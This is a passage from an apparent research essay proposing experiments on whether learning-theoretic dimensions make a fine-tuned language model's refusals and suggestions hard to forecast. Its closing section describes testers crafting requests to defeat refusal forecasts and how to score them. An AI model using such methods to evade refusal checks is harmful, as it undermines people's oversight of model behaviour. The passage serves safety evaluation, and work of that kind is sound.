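| --- | --- | --- | --- |
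| Exactly one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first few on the list, from none to all | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Any combination | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The experimenters choose 64 narrow topics and randomly assign each a response from the set. They fine-tune five copies of a small open model for each of the nine sets, with a new assignment each time, because all the answers from a single copy would share the same chance effects of training. They then send each copy new requests on the same topics, including borderline and disguised ones so that it doesn't refuse everything, and count the suggestions it wrongly adds or omits. Before each answer, forecasters predict whether the copy will refuse and which suggestions it will make. The forecasters may send the copy other prompts but not the test requests.

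If the Littlestone dimension determines how hard the answers are to get right or to forecast, errors should stay level in the "exactly one" family and rise equally in the other two. If the number of responses determines this instead, errors should rise in all three. If the VC dimension does, errors should rise only in the "any combination" family. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of items on which the responses show every possible pattern. It equals the Littlestone dimension for the "any combination" family and is 1 for the other two. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) gives the standard proof that the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension.

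Longer responses also offer more chances for error. The experimenters can even out the average length by adding suggestions that appear in every response, since these don't affect either dimension.

Some relation between dimension and errors would not be surprising. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* simulated two learners on randomly chosen intervals with the items in random order:

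| Littlestone dimension | Average mistakes, learner with the best worst-case bound | Average mistakes, simpler learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 22 | 11.0 | 8.0 |

Both learners made more mistakes as the dimension rose, but the number of possible intervals also rose, from 121 to about 8.4 million, so we can't tell from the simulation which change mattered. The learner with the better mistake bound also did worse on average, so a good bound doesn't reliably predict average performance.

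### Whether knowing the dimension helps

A further experiment would test Spelda and Stritecky's central inference, that nobody can predict the model's answer because nobody can compute a certain bound. They suggest that a user who knew even the approximate dimension could be thought of as knowing some of the safe responses, and could therefore try to predict the answer. The experimenters could randomly assign forecasters to three groups, giving one no extra information, another the exact dimension, and the third the full list of safe responses.

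The worst result for the theory would be that knowing the dimension doesn't help forecasters, and that they predict refusal equally well in all three groups and for every size of set. The full list might still help them predict the suggestions. That would mean that not knowing the responses makes exact wording hard to predict, but not refusal, and that not knowing the dimension isn't the obstacle in either case.

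The experimenters should decide beforehand how small an improvement would be negligible, and conclude that the dimension doesn't help only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. Failing to find a difference is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this procedure, and also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference is a false alarm.

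Spelda and Stritecky could fairly object to the small experiment on the grounds that the theorem is about large sets and creates no difficulty for sets whose dimension is known. A researcher could partly answer this by comparing an orderly set with an irregular one of the same size and dimension, such as 100 responses with randomly chosen suggestions. A formula gives the orderly set's dimension, while finding the irregular set's dimension requires a long calculation. If the difficulty of the calculation matters, forecasts should be worse for the irregular set. If they aren't, Spelda and Stritecky would need to say how large a set must be before forecasts begin to fail, because otherwise no experiment could count against their claim.

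None of these experiments could contradict the weaker claim that no forecast comes with a guarantee. But they would provide the first experimental evidence for the paper's argument if forecasts got worse as the dimension rose, with the number and length of responses held fixed, and improved once forecasters knew the dimension.

### Requests chosen to defeat the forecast

Requests that testers write to fool the forecaster need to be tested and scored separately from ordinary requests. Averaging the two sets of results would give a number that depends mostly on how many requests of each kind the experimenters included. Conformal guarantees don't cover requests written to fool the forecaster.

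Experimenters should score this test by the gap between the forecast and the measured refusal rate. If they counted wrong yes-or-no predictions instead, a tester could look for requests that the model refuses half the time, on which every forecaster is wrong half the time. For example, a tester might succeed by finding a request where the gap exceeds 50 percentage points, within 100 attempts. The experimenters should confirm each success with 20 new answers from the model, because a tester who tries many requests will sometimes find a large gap by luck. They should also report the direction of the error, because an unexpected answer is usually more dangerous than an unexpected refusal.

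The sample size should be the number of testers, because one tester's attempts usually follow the same few ideas. If 40 testers make 100 attempts each and every attempt fails, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, on the share of similar testers who would succeed. Dividing 3 by the 4,000 attempts instead would make the limit far too low. The 7.5% applies only to people with similar skill, time and access to the forecaster, so the experimenters have to report all three.
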